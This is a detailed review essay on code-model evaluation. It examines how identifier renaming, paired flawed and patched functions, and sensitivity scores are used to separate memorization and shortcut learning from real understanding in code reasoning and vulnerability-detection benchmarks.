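DeepSeek V3 gave no old answers on LiveCodeBench under any naming, but look-alike names lowered its accuracy from 99.3% to 91.8%. An evaluator who saw only those two scores might have attributed the drop to contamination. The check for old answers may have missed some recall, but the other three kinds of renaming removed the original names just as completely, and DeepSeek still scored at least 97.2% under each. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the look-alike names themselves.

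GPT-4o's results could lead an evaluator to make the opposite error. Misleading names reduced its old answers from 13 to 2 but lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Look-alike names left more old answers and lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. For both GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, the renaming that suppressed recall the most also lowered the score the least. An evaluator who had only the scores for the original and misleading names would have concluded that GPT-4o was not relying on memory at all. The model could evidently work out most of the answers it might otherwise have recalled.

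The summaries fit this pattern too. GPT-4o's summary scores fell by 28.6 points for whole classes on ClassEval and by 3.3 points on LiveCodeBench, although it gave only one old answer on ClassEval and 13 on LiveCodeBench. If lost recall had caused the declines, the larger one should have been on LiveCodeBench.

Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf, which they present as a more reliable measure of reasoning. As evidence, they cite the modest gaps between original and renamed scores. Averaged over the four kinds of renaming, the models lost between about 2 and 7 points, but losses can vary widely with the kind of renaming. DeepSeek V3 lost 0.2 points with terms from an unrelated field and 20.7 with look-alike names. A small gap is also better evidence that a model copes with new names than that the benchmark has eliminated recall. Now that the renamed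 classes are public, later models can train on them. The paper's results better support its other recommendation, to add new inputs with new answers, because a memorized output then scores no points.

### Newer models

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, ran a similar output-prediction test on CRUXEval, a public set of short Python functions. They replaced the names with common ones from other Python projects, which were unlikely to suit the code. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.

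GPT-5.2's accuracy fell after renaming and after two changes that left the names alone. The drop after renaming looks like lost recall. Accuracy also dropped to 79.6% when the researchers changed the inputs but not the code, and to 76.2% when they kept both and added instructions to the prompt about data types and errors. Memorization could explain all three drops if GPT-5.2 had learned the questions in their exact published form and could otherwise answer about three quarters of them.

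General brittleness would also explain these results. In about 4% of the cases that GPT-5.2 had previously answered correctly, the longer prompt led it to predict an error that did not occur, probably because the new instructions mentioned errors. Spiess and colleagues report accuracy on the changed inputs but not how often GPT-5.2 gave the old answer, which would help distinguish recall from brittleness.

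People are unlikely to have memorized a benchmark, so they can serve as a rough control for memorization. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the outputs of 20 short programs in an earlier experiment. Meaningless names lowered the students' accuracy from 40.5% to 38.7%. Beginners fell from 34.2% to 26.7%, while the most experienced group improved slightly, so the groups were probably too small to give a dependable estimate. The strongest model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading names.

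The scoring method can also cause scores to fall after renaming. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested renaming on TLA+, a language engineers use to describe a system's design and check it for errors. The model translates an English description into TLA+. Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by about a third, from 28.3% to 18.2%.

Most of this loss came from how answers were checked, not from memory. The checking program looked for certain parts of the answer by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description left out at least one required name. In the original tasks, a model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`. After renaming, the required name was an unguessable random string, and Opus 4.8's success rate on those 78 tasks fell from 11.3% to zero. Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behavior on the 90 tasks that allowed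 it. Opus 4.8's score fell only from 38.4% to 35.3%, a difference that could be chance, and GPT-5 scored 10.9% before and after renaming. A security benchmark would have the same fault if its scoring script searched an agent's report for the original function names.

Bisharat and colleagues also fine-tuned models on known halves of the task set. On tasks a model had not been fine-tuned on, renaming lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score by 4.9 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 1.3, though the 1.3-point drop is within chance variation. They attribute these drops to the unfamiliar names. However, the specifications came from public repositories, so the models may have seen some of them before the fine-tuning, and part of the 4.9-point drop could still come from lost recall.

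Fine-tuning raised the probability that the models assigned to the reference answers they had seen, and renaming identifiers removed only about half of that increase. Much of what a model has learned about a program can therefore persist after every identifier is renamed.

### Restoring the original names

Recall could also survive renaming if a model can work out the original names and then remember what goes with them. In *More Context, Mixed Results* (November 2026), Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues measured how well models restore names in 51 recent Java projects. They used three standard tools to replace the names of classes, methods and fields (the variables that belong to a class) with short, meaningless ones. Each model received one method at a time, with the replaced names marked, and had to propose the originals. Names from outside libraries stayed readable.

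The models seldom recovered the exact names. Given only the method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash restored 9.9% of names, Qwen3-30B restored 5.7% and OLMo 3.1 restored 4.6%. DeepSeek's best overall result was 16.4%, when it could also see the rest of the class and the target method's callers and callees. Field names were easier, and DeepSeek restored 32.9% of them when a search tool supplied related code from the project.

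Exact matches understate how much meaning the models recovered. In one example, Qwen proposed `getResource` where the original was `getURL`, and `logger` where it was `log`. A model may be able to infer what kind of program it is reading from approximate names like these, and to identify the project from a few distinctive names. The low exact-match rates make it unlikely that these models could reconstruct all of a program's names, but they do not rule out that the models could recognize the program.

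The choice of projects also limits how far the result applies to contaminated benchmarks. Queyrut and colleagues picked new repositories to keep recall out of the measurement, so a model might do much better on a famous program that appeared many times in its training data. OLMo's training data is public, so they could check it for copies. They found no complete files but found some matching methods, which they removed. They could not make the same check for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was released in July 2026, after some of the projects appeared, so its higher scores may include some recall. They point out that a correct name can come from recognizing the code instead of understanding it. Successful restoration is therefore as ambiguous as a high benchmark score. None of the three models tested is among today's strongest, which may recover more names.

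A model may not need the original names. In Wen, Guo and colleagues' *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), GPT-4.1 translated programs from four languages into Python. It succeeded on 92.9% of the originals and 90.0% of the versions altered by five methods, including two forms of renaming. Asking it to restore the altered code before translating lowered the rate to 86.8%. GPT-4.1 may have recognized some of the problems despite the changes, because the programs came from versions of HumanEval, a benchmark public since 2021, and the finished function had to have a specified name.

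Models' internal signals also suggest that they can follow a program without its names. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) examined whether these signals reveal a variable's role, such as stepping through a list. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the accuracy of this reading by at most 0.017, to between 0.878 and 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The surrounding names and comments stayed in place, which may have helped. Still, a model that can identify each variable's role has some of what it would need to recognize a renamed program by its structure.

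## A memorization score for vulnerability datasets

Le and colleagues could count old answers because they could change a program's input and compute the new right answer. Vulnerability datasets seldom allow this, since the answer is often just "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". In *Learned or Memorized?* (ICSE 2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues instead look for memorization by measuring how sharply a model's performance falls as they rename more and more of a program's variables.

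Djiré and colleagues' most surprising result was on CVEFixes, a public collection of vulnerable code and the patches that fixed it. A high score suggests memorization, and researchers had long suspected that models were trained on CVEFixes, yet all eight models in the study scored below 0.1. On five other vulnerability datasets, most scores were between 0.4 and 0.8. Djiré and colleagues infer that the models have learned general vulnerability patterns from data like CVEFixes. But they do not report how often the models were right about the original code, and a model that cannot detect vulnerabilities at all could also score below 0.1.

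### From a hypothesis to a score

According to the perturbation-sensitivity hypothesis, a model's performance drops abruptly when a memorized item is altered slightly, but declines gradually when the model understands the item. Djiré and colleagues illustrate this by adding errors to two texts and having GPT-4o complete them. Performance dropped suddenly on a Shakespeare poem, which the model had memorized, and declined gradually on a BBC text too recent to have been in its training data. This is weak evidence that the hypothesis applies to code, because the illustration uses only two texts, both in English.

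The quantity they want to know is the memorization advantage, the difference between how well a model handles an item it has seen and a similar one it has not:

advantage = |*p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x′*)|

Here *x* is an item from the training data, *x′* is a similar unseen item, and *p* is the probability that the model gives the output *y*. Computing the advantage requires knowing what the model was trained on. Djiré and colleagues lacked complete information about that, so they measured sensitivity to changes instead and treated it as a sign of the advantage.

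For tasks that start from code, they replaced variable names with random ones, renaming more variables at each of five levels. They asked the model for three answers to each version and averaged its performance. The score is the largest fall between one level and the next:

sensitivity = max<sub>*k*</sub> (*P*<sub>*k*</sub> − *P*<sub>*k*+1</sub>)

where *P*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average performance at level *k*. (The paper's own formula subtracts distances from the right answer, which would reverse the sign, but its algorithm and text describe a fall in performance.) For tasks that start from a description in English, they paraphrased the description.

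The table gives invented results for four programs, with performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and level 0 as the original code.

| Program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden failure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gradual decline | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Steady success | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
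| Steady failure | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the program with a gradual decline, the model loses 0.50 in total but never more than 0.10 in one step, so its memorization score is low. The score is also the same, 0.05, for a program the model nearly always gets right and one it nearly always gets wrong.

### Eight models and 19 benchmarks

Djiré and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, all released before 2025: DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder, CodeLlama, Codestral, OpenCoder, WizardCoder and Magicoder. Current models are much better at finding vulnerabilities, and their scores could be quite different.

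The 19 benchmarks cover five tasks. Typical scores were below 0.3 for summarizing code, mostly below 0.4 for writing it, and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. In program repair, the models scored 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5 to 0.8 on the other two benchmarks. Researchers also suspect leakage of Defects4J, which is a set of bugs from Java projects.

Scores varied most in vulnerability detection. All eight models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, but mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 on VulDetectBench, VulnPatchPairs, Devign, ReVeal and DiverseVul. The difference between CVEFixes and the rest is statistically significant (p < 0.001), so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show what caused it.

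### Low accuracy and low scores

Djiré and colleagues built on an earlier score that takes accuracy into account. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, tested models on puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Their score is

memorization = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles and keeps 60% of those successes scores 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. A model that solves only 5% can't score above 0.05, however much it has memorized. Xie and colleagues therefore take a low score as a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

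The same limit applies to the score in *Learned or Memorized?*, because a model cannot lose more performance than it started with. The limit may also have affected a result that Djiré and colleagues cite in support of their hypothesis. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found that the more accurate models lost more accuracy, while the less accurate ones lost no significant amount. They suggest that the better models rely more on familiar wording, but the weaker models also had fewer right answers to lose.

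Yes-or-no questions complicate this, because a model with no skill still gets about half of them right. Its score then depends on how it guesses. If it labels every function vulnerable, renaming never changes its answers and it scores zero. If it instead guesses at random each time, and each answer counts as right or wrong, the largest fall across six versions with three answers each would average about 0.5. That is within the range Djiré and colleagues found for the other five datasets. Unskilled models could therefore produce both the low scores on CVEFixes and the higher scores elsewhere, if they tended to repeat one answer on CVEFixes and varied their answers on the others.

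Separate tests suggest that models of this generation had little skill at detecting vulnerabilities. In *To Err is Machine*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 386 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on vulnerable code and its accuracy on safe code, so guessing scores 50%. Each model scored between 50% and 55% with its best prompt. StarCoder scored 52.2%, Code Llama 52.6%, WizardCoder 52.4% and Magicoder 50.9%, though some were different sizes from those Djiré and colleagues used. Scores on short textbook examples ranged from 42% to 67%. Earl Barr co-authored both papers.

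In the same experiment, the models failed to tell the vulnerable version from the fixed one in 69.7% of pairs on average. A model that gives the same answer before and after a security fix may well do the same when variables are renamed, without understanding the code.

CVEFixes also has unreliable labels. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) quotes an estimate that only 51.7% of the functions CVEFixes labels vulnerable really are. The dataset labels as vulnerable every function that a security patch changed, including those changed for other reasons. Even a model that classified every function correctly would therefore fail to match many of these labels.

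This evidence makes it hard to believe that the eight models understood vulnerabilities well in general. It does not prove that low accuracy caused the low scores on CVEFixes, because the models were probably weak on the other five datasets too. Something about CVEFixes must have made their answers more stable, perhaps the length of its functions or the form of the question. The accuracy on each dataset, and how often each model answered "vulnerable", would show whether the models were answering correctly or just repeating the same answer.

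### Duplicated code and tolerance

Memorization could also produce a low score. Djiré and colleagues concede that if an item appears many times in the training data, a model may learn to tolerate small changes around it without any broader understanding. Such a model would fail only when the code was changed more than their renaming changes it. They suggest this may have happened with CVEFixes and Defects4J.

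The idea is plausible for well-known vulnerabilities. Developers copy popular libraries into other projects and edit them, so a model's training data may contain many slightly different versions of the same flawed function. A renamed version would then be one more variation. Renaming also leaves the rest of the code unchanged, and a model can still recall code after its names change.

Ding and colleagues provide some indirect support. They split several datasets into training and test portions and measured the share of vulnerable test functions that also appeared in the training portion, ignoring differences in formatting. The share was 18.9% for CVEFixes, 3.3% for DiverseVul and 0.6% for Devign. CVEFixes therefore had the highest share of copies and the lowest sensitivity. But three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and copies within a dataset are only a rough guide to how often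 its functions appear in a model's training data.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of repeated training by training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on a known set of puzzles. Both models were generally less consistent on the training puzzles than on new ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But with more passes through the training puzzles, Llama 3 became more consistent on the ones it solved, even as its memorization score rose. Xie and colleagues attribute the greater consistency to better reasoning, since the model also improved on new puzzles. Whatever the cause, repeated training on an item can make a model less sensitive to changes in it.

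Rewording a puzzle or renaming its characters usually revealed less memorization than changing its logic so that the answer was different. Renaming variables in a program is closer to the first kind of change, so it may miss memorization that changing the program's behavior would expose.

### High scores and known exposure

A high score is also ambiguous. Djiré and colleagues list two possible causes, memorization and knowledge gaps, where the model has not learned enough about a type of problem to handle variations of it. Unstable guessing is a third possible cause. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and found that accuracy varied by an average of 74.7 percentage points across different valid phrasings of the same problems. Swings this large can occur without any memorization.

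One way to check the score is to compare it with measurements of how much of a benchmark appears in a model's training data. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched the public training data of the first StarCoder model for copies of benchmark items and confirmed the matches by hand. The table shows their results beside the sensitivity scores.

| Dataset | Task | Items found in StarCoder's training data | Sensitivity across the eight models |
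|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repair | 100% | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| ConDefects | Repair | 0.3% | About 0.7 (median) |
| Defects4J | Repair | 0.4% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Devign | Vulnerability detection | 0.3% | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| VulnPatchPairs | Vulnerability detection | 0% | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| CVEFixes | Vulnerability detection | 0.7%, for a repair set that combines it with BigVul | Below 0.1 |

The two measures do not agree. ConDefects, a benchmark designed to avoid leakage, had the highest sensitivity of the repair benchmarks for most models. QuixBugs, which was entirely in the training data, did not stand out from ConDefects. Djiré and colleagues attribute the high scores on ConDefects to bugs that require understanding more of the surrounding code, an explanation based on difficulty rather than memorization.

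The overlap figures cover only one model's training data, and the other models were trained on different data. Zhou and colleagues also compared each benchmark item with whole files, so a short vulnerable function inside a long file would not have been similar enough to count. The true overlap for the vulnerability datasets may therefore be higher.

The score did better on APPS, a set of programming problems. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8, far above the other models' scores on APPS and its own scores on other code-generation benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues say StarCoder's training data included APPS, so the high score correctly pointed to a model with known exposure. But they say the training data also included CodeContests, another set of programming problems in the study, and StarCoder's score there did not stand out in the same way.

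Exposure does not always lead to high accuracy, either. Zhou and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter StarCoder model solved 4.4% of the leaked APPS test problems on its first attempt, compared with 0.9% of the others. If performance means passing the tests, the model's average score on the leaked problems could hardly rise above 0.04, even though it had seen all of them.

### Applying the score to a public dataset

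When it is unknown whether a model was trained on a public vulnerability dataset, a high score shows that the model's answers depend on variable names. It doesn't show how much of the dataset the model has seen or how many points of accuracy came from recall. Comparing several models on the same dataset is more informative, because a difficult dataset should make most of them unstable. If only one model is unusually sensitive, as StarCoder was on APPS, there is good reason to investigate its training data.

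A low score doesn't show that a dataset is uncontaminated. The model may fail on both the original and the transformed items. High accuracy on the originals rules that out, but the model could still either understand the code or have memorized it well enough to recognize it after renaming. For the few models with public training data, researchers can search that data for the items. *Model See Model Do* (2026), a study of whether models prefer buggy or corrected code, does this with the Stack v2, the dataset used to train StarCoder2.

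Recent vulnerabilities could serve as a control because models did not see them in training. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) collects 200 vulnerabilities from Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onward, after the release of the language models it evaluates. An evaluator could rename variables in that code and in CVEFixes and compare the effects, but only with a model that can detect vulnerabilities. Lu and Lagaisse tested four open models, including DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and all had an F1 score below 5.5%. F1 combines the share of a model's warnings that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions it finds, and a perfect detector scores 100%. A high F1 is hard to reach on this collection because only about 2% of its functions are vulnerable. Still, these models make so few correct detections that renaming variables would reveal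 little about what they remember.

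## Vulnerability detection and repair on altered code

Researchers were rewriting code to test security models for shortcut learning before contamination became a common worry. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that often accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. For example, a detector might learn that long functions full of pointers are usually the vulnerable ones in its training data. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) found that rewriting code lowered the average accuracy of six detectors by only 2.5 points, from 65.7% to 63.2%. Accuracy was 43.4%, worse than guessing, when the safe functions in the test were patched versions of the flawed ones.

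A memorized answer helps a model only with code it has seen or a close copy, while a shortcut works on any code that has the feature it relies on, including code written after the model's training. Both inflate scores, and a rewrite can disrupt either one. Evaluators can distinguish them with a control set of unseen code, because a rewrite that breaks a shortcut should lower the score there about as much as on familiar code.

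### Six detectors and eleven transformations

The six detectors were small language models, such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder, pre-trained on large collections of code. Risse and Böhme fine-tuned them (trained them further) to classify individual C functions as vulnerable or not. The main dataset, Devign, contained 26,400 functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU.

Of the eleven transformations, two rename identifiers, two reorder code, five insert material that has no effect on the result, and one removes comments. The last applies one of the other ten, chosen at random, to each function. Renaming lowered the detectors' accuracy by about one point or less. Some of the insertions lowered it much more, including one that only added a comment.

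Other researchers had found that training on rewritten code restores the lost accuracy. Risse and Böhme varied the transformations used in training and in testing to see whether such training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

| Training code | Test code | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.7% |
| Original | Rewritten | 63.2% |
| Rewritten in the same way as the test code | Rewritten | 65.0% |
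| Rewritten in a different way | Rewritten | 62.5% |

Training on the same transformation recovered most of the lost performance, but training on a different one made the result slightly worse. The same pattern held on a second dataset, VulDeePecker. Training on a random mix of the other transformations helped somewhat, which Risse and Böhme had expected because several of their transformations resemble one another.

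Training a model on renamed code can make renaming a less reliable contamination check. The model's score may hold steady under renaming because of that training, regardless of what it has memorized or how well it can analyze code.

Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection*, also found that detectors were unstable under small changes that preserve a function's meaning. The detectors in both studies are far smaller than today's models, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest, but the problem with patched code has persisted.

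### Pairs of flawed and patched functions

Risse and Böhme built the VulnPatchPairs dataset to test the detectors on patches. Half of its 26,200 functions are flawed functions from Devign, and the other half are the same functions after the developers fixed them. Djiré and colleagues later used it as one of their datasets for measuring sensitivity to renaming.

A patch may only add a check on the length of an input. This barely changes the text, but it changes the right answer from "vulnerable" to "safe". Renaming can alter every line without changing the right answer, so a model that judges code by its general appearance can pass a renaming test by giving the same answer twice. To pass a test that pairs the vulnerable and patched versions of the same code, a model has to notice the few lines that matter and give two different answers.

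The invented results below show why accuracy alone can mislead. Each model judges 100 flawed functions and their 100 patched versions, then judges all 200 again with new names.

| Model | Flawed functions it flags | Patched functions it clears | Accuracy | Accuracy after renaming | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 25 |
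| Has some skill but relies on names | 70 | 60 | 65% | 57% | 45 |

The model that flags every sample as vulnerable gives the same answers after the code is altered, so it looks perfectly robust. Accuracy falls only for the one model with any skill, so ranking the models by change in accuracy alone would put that model last.

Real models do behave like the first row. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave CodeLlama-13B 25,536 functions, of which 646 were flawed. The model flagged practically every function. Its accuracy was only 2.5% because so few were flawed, but it would have scored 100% on a test containing only flawed functions. PDBERT, a small detector, made the opposite mistake after training on data with few flaws. It reached 97.6% accuracy on the same functions but found only 3.9% of the flawed ones.

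A detector that gives the same answer for both versions in every pair scores exactly 50%. The six detectors averaged 43.4%, so together they got more pairs backwards than right, flagging the patched version and clearing the flawed one. They probably treated something that patches add, perhaps the checks themselves, as a sign of a flaw.

Neither bad labels nor truncated code can explain such a low score. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labeled vulnerable, they found a flaw in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide on nine. Even if the other 32 were all safe, a perfect detector would get one of the two answers right in each affected pair and score about 84% overall. Detectors like CodeBERT also read only the first 512 tokens of a function. In another dataset, Li and colleagues found that this limit made the two halves of 27% of pairs look identical, which pulls a score toward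 50% but not below it.

Training on pairs raised accuracy on pairs to 59.8%, so the detectors learned something from them. But they scored only 55.9% on the ordinary Devign test, compared with 65.7% for detectors trained on ordinary data. If either kind of training had taught the detectors what makes code vulnerable, it should have carried over better to the other test.

Pairs of flawed and patched code are a good test for shortcuts but a weaker test for memorization. FFmpeg's flawed and patched versions are public, along with developers' messages explaining the fixes. A model that had memorized this material could answer correctly for both versions without analyzing the code. To rule that out, an evaluator would need pairs from after the model's training cutoff.

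### Repairing rewritten vulnerabilities

Contamination threatens tests of repair more directly, because the fix for a known vulnerability is usually public too. In *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities*, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced VJBench, a benchmark of known Java vulnerabilities, and rewrote vulnerable functions to reduce the effect of leaked data. They renamed identifiers and changed the structure of the code, for example by converting loops, reversing conditions and reordering statements. Cheng and Yang (2025) write in *CFCEval* that the rewritten set includes 35 vulnerabilities from an older collection, Vul4J.

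Renaming has an advantage in a repair test that it lacks in a detection test, because a model that copies a memorized patch word for word will use the old names, and the result usually won't compile in the renamed program. Old names in a proposed repair would also be good evidence of recall, like the old answers that Le and colleagues counted. But renaming doesn't prevent less literal recall. A model may remember only that the fix was to add a length check, and it can write that check with the new names.

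Cheng and Yang extended the method to four languages. They selected 33 vulnerabilities, 12 in Java and seven each in Python, C++ and Ruby, covering 25 types of weakness. They report 106 transformed variants, but their table lists only 73: 33 renamed versions, 20 restructured ones and 20 with both changes. The total reaches 106 only if it includes the 33 originals. They restructured all 12 Java examples but only two of the seven in C++ and one of the seven in Ruby, so the test for those two languages consists almost entirely of renaming.

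CFCEval records whether a model repairs the original vulnerability and whether it repairs the rewritten one. Cheng and Yang observed that models could repair only a small portion of either set, so the success rate has little room to fall on the rewritten code. With 33 originals, one extra repair also changes the success rate by about three percentage points.

Another difficulty is that one of CFCEval's measures requires an exact match with the developers' fix, which rejects other valid repairs and gives full credit to a memorized one. For failed repairs, CFCEval measures how closely the attempt resembles the developers' fix in its keywords, operators and text strings. Cheng and Yang treat this resemblance as a sign of progress toward secure code, but a model that had partly memorized the fix would produce it too. Running the repaired program against tests would avoid both problems.

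### A larger test of rewritten functions

Li and colleagues evaluated 18 models, from small detectors to GPT-5 Mini. To test robustness, they ran several of the better ones on 48,182 new versions of 23,144 C and C++ functions, made by rewriting conditions, loops and comparisons. Average balanced accuracy fell by 1.3% to 15.8%, depending on the kind of rewrite.

Masking every variable name and text string lowered performance by about 1% on average. The models' answers changed more than that, because they raised fewer false alarms but missed more real flaws, and the two effects nearly canceled out. Formatting could matter more than names. PDBERT's performance fell by about 6.9% when the researchers removed line breaks, which its training data had kept. That drop probably reflects the mismatch between training and test formats, so an evaluator can't use it to judge memorization.

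The 15.8% figure may overstate the effect of the rewrite. Li and colleagues applied each rule separately everywhere it fitted, so a function with ten loops produced ten new versions, while one without loops produced none. Long, complicated functions therefore make up more of the rewritten set than of the original one. Unless the researchers weighted the originals in the same way, some of the fall could come from testing the models on harder functions.

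They also had material for a control set of unseen code. The 25,536 functions they gave to CodeLlama came from code changes made between October 2023 and October 2024, after the training cutoffs of almost all the models. But they applied the rewrites only to the older set.

On unaltered code, the small detectors scored 5.9 points lower on the newer functions than on the older ones. This gap does not measure memorization, because only the older test functions came from the same source as the detectors' fine-tuning data.

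### The "Semantic Trap" in fine-tuned models

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, applied the pair test to larger models. They coined the term "Semantic Trap" for when a model distinguishes flawed functions from unrelated safe ones but not from their patched versions, does better on pairs when the patch changes more of the text, and loses accuracy under harmless rewrites.

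They fine-tuned five models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions. One dataset combined these with unrelated safe functions, and the other combined them with their patched versions. They trained some models to give only a verdict and others to write out their reasoning as well, using explanations from a stronger model that had been shown the correct answer.

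The table shows averages for the five models after training on the unrelated functions.

| Trained to give | Safe functions in the test | Flawed functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Unrelated | 83.4% | 24.7% |
| Verdict only | Patched versions | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Reasoning and verdict | Unrelated | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning and verdict | Patched versions | 60.4% | 55.8% |

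On the paired test, the verdict-only models flagged almost every function, yet their F1 scores were between 72% and 73%, higher than those of any model trained on pairs. The published rates imply that about 57% of the functions were flawed, so a program that flagged every function would also have an F1 of about 73%.

Written reasoning reduced false alarms on patched code from 94.6% to 55.8%, which Huang and colleagues count as a significant improvement. But the models also flagged far fewer of the flawed functions. The gap between the rates at which they flagged flawed and patched code, which shows how well they distinguish the two, grew only from about 3 points to about 5, so most of the drop in false alarms came from the models flagging less code overall.

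The same figures suggest that memorization may have contributed. Both datasets contain the same flawed functions, and a model's answer for a flawed function doesn't depend on which safe functions are in the test. The verdict-only models should therefore have flagged about the same share of flawed functions in both tests, but the shares were 83.4% and 97.3%. Huang and colleagues used nine-tenths of each dataset for training and one-tenth for testing. If they split the two datasets separately, about 90% of the flawed functions in the paired test would have appeared, labeled vulnerable, in the other dataset's training data.

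In that case, the models flagged the flawed functions because they had memorized them, and flagged the patched versions because those looked almost the same. If the models had relied purely on a shortcut, judging these functions only by general patterns, they should have flagged the patched versions about as often as unfamiliar flawed code, roughly 83% of the time instead of 95%. This is an inference from the published percentages, and a difference in difficulty between the two test sets could also explain part of the gap. Using the same split for both datasets would settle whether it does.

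The evidence for the second symptom is weak. Verdict-only models did better on pairs with larger patches, but the correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a small patch is harder even for a human expert to spot.

For the third symptom, Huang and colleagues rewrote the test functions in seven ways, most of them similar to those of Risse and Böhme. The verdict-only models lost between 3.9 and 7.2 points of F1, while the models that wrote out their reasoning mostly lost no more than 1.1. The team concludes that reasoning makes models more robust. But the reasoning models had little accuracy to lose on pairs. Even after training on pairs, they were right only 52% to 54% of the time, less often than a program that flagged everything.

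The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested on real projects had to produce an input that triggered the flaw, so they could not have succeeded with a lucky or careless answer. A yes-or-no question needs another safeguard against such answers, such as checking the model's explanation.

### Checking the reason as well as the verdict

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether code was vulnerable and what the cause was. They used 114 real vulnerabilities, each with its patched version, and tested two prompts. One prompt gave only the code and its context, and the other also named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 compared each stated cause with a reference diagnosis that human experts had checked. When the researchers reviewed 400 of GPT-5's judgments by hand, they disagreed with 9% of its "mismatch" verdicts and 1.5% of its "match" verdicts.

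Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong reason. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the faulty line as good practice, so following its advice would not have fixed it. No model gave sound answers for both halves in more than 30% of the pairs.

For the rewriting experiment, Lu and colleagues switched to 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small artificial programs for testing security tools. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then applied the 26 transformations from CODEMORPH, the tool by Rao and colleagues. They left the lines that caused each flaw unchanged. Every altered program had to compile, and two of the researchers checked that it still behaved like the original.

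The table shows reasoning F1 before and after the changes. This measure counts a flagged flaw as found only if the stated cause is right.

| Model | Code only | Type of weakness named |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 → 72.1 | 88.7 → 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 → 57.8 | 86.7 → 71.1 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 → 23.6 | 92.8 → 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 → 22.9 | 96.0 → 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 → 24.1 | 51.5 → 57.8 |
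| Average of all ten models | 53.5 → 26.8 | 62.0 → 47.5 |

With the code-only prompt, the average score fell by half. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to reliance on surface features. But naming the type of weakness in the prompt reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss from 46 points to 16, which suggests another cause. The inserted code may have given models more possible flaws to flag, and flagging the wrong lines counts as a failure. Naming the weakness tells the model which other flaws to ignore.

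Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the altered programs when the prompt named the weakness. Lu and colleagues found that it recognized the inserted code as artificial and suspect that its developer trained it on such changes. A capable model might also notice pointless code without special training.

The published rates are consistent with 50 flawed programs in the original set and 52 in the altered one, so the two sets don't match exactly. It is also unclear whether the originals in the comparison still had the comments that revealed the flaws. If they did, part of the fall came from removing those comments rather than from the transformations.

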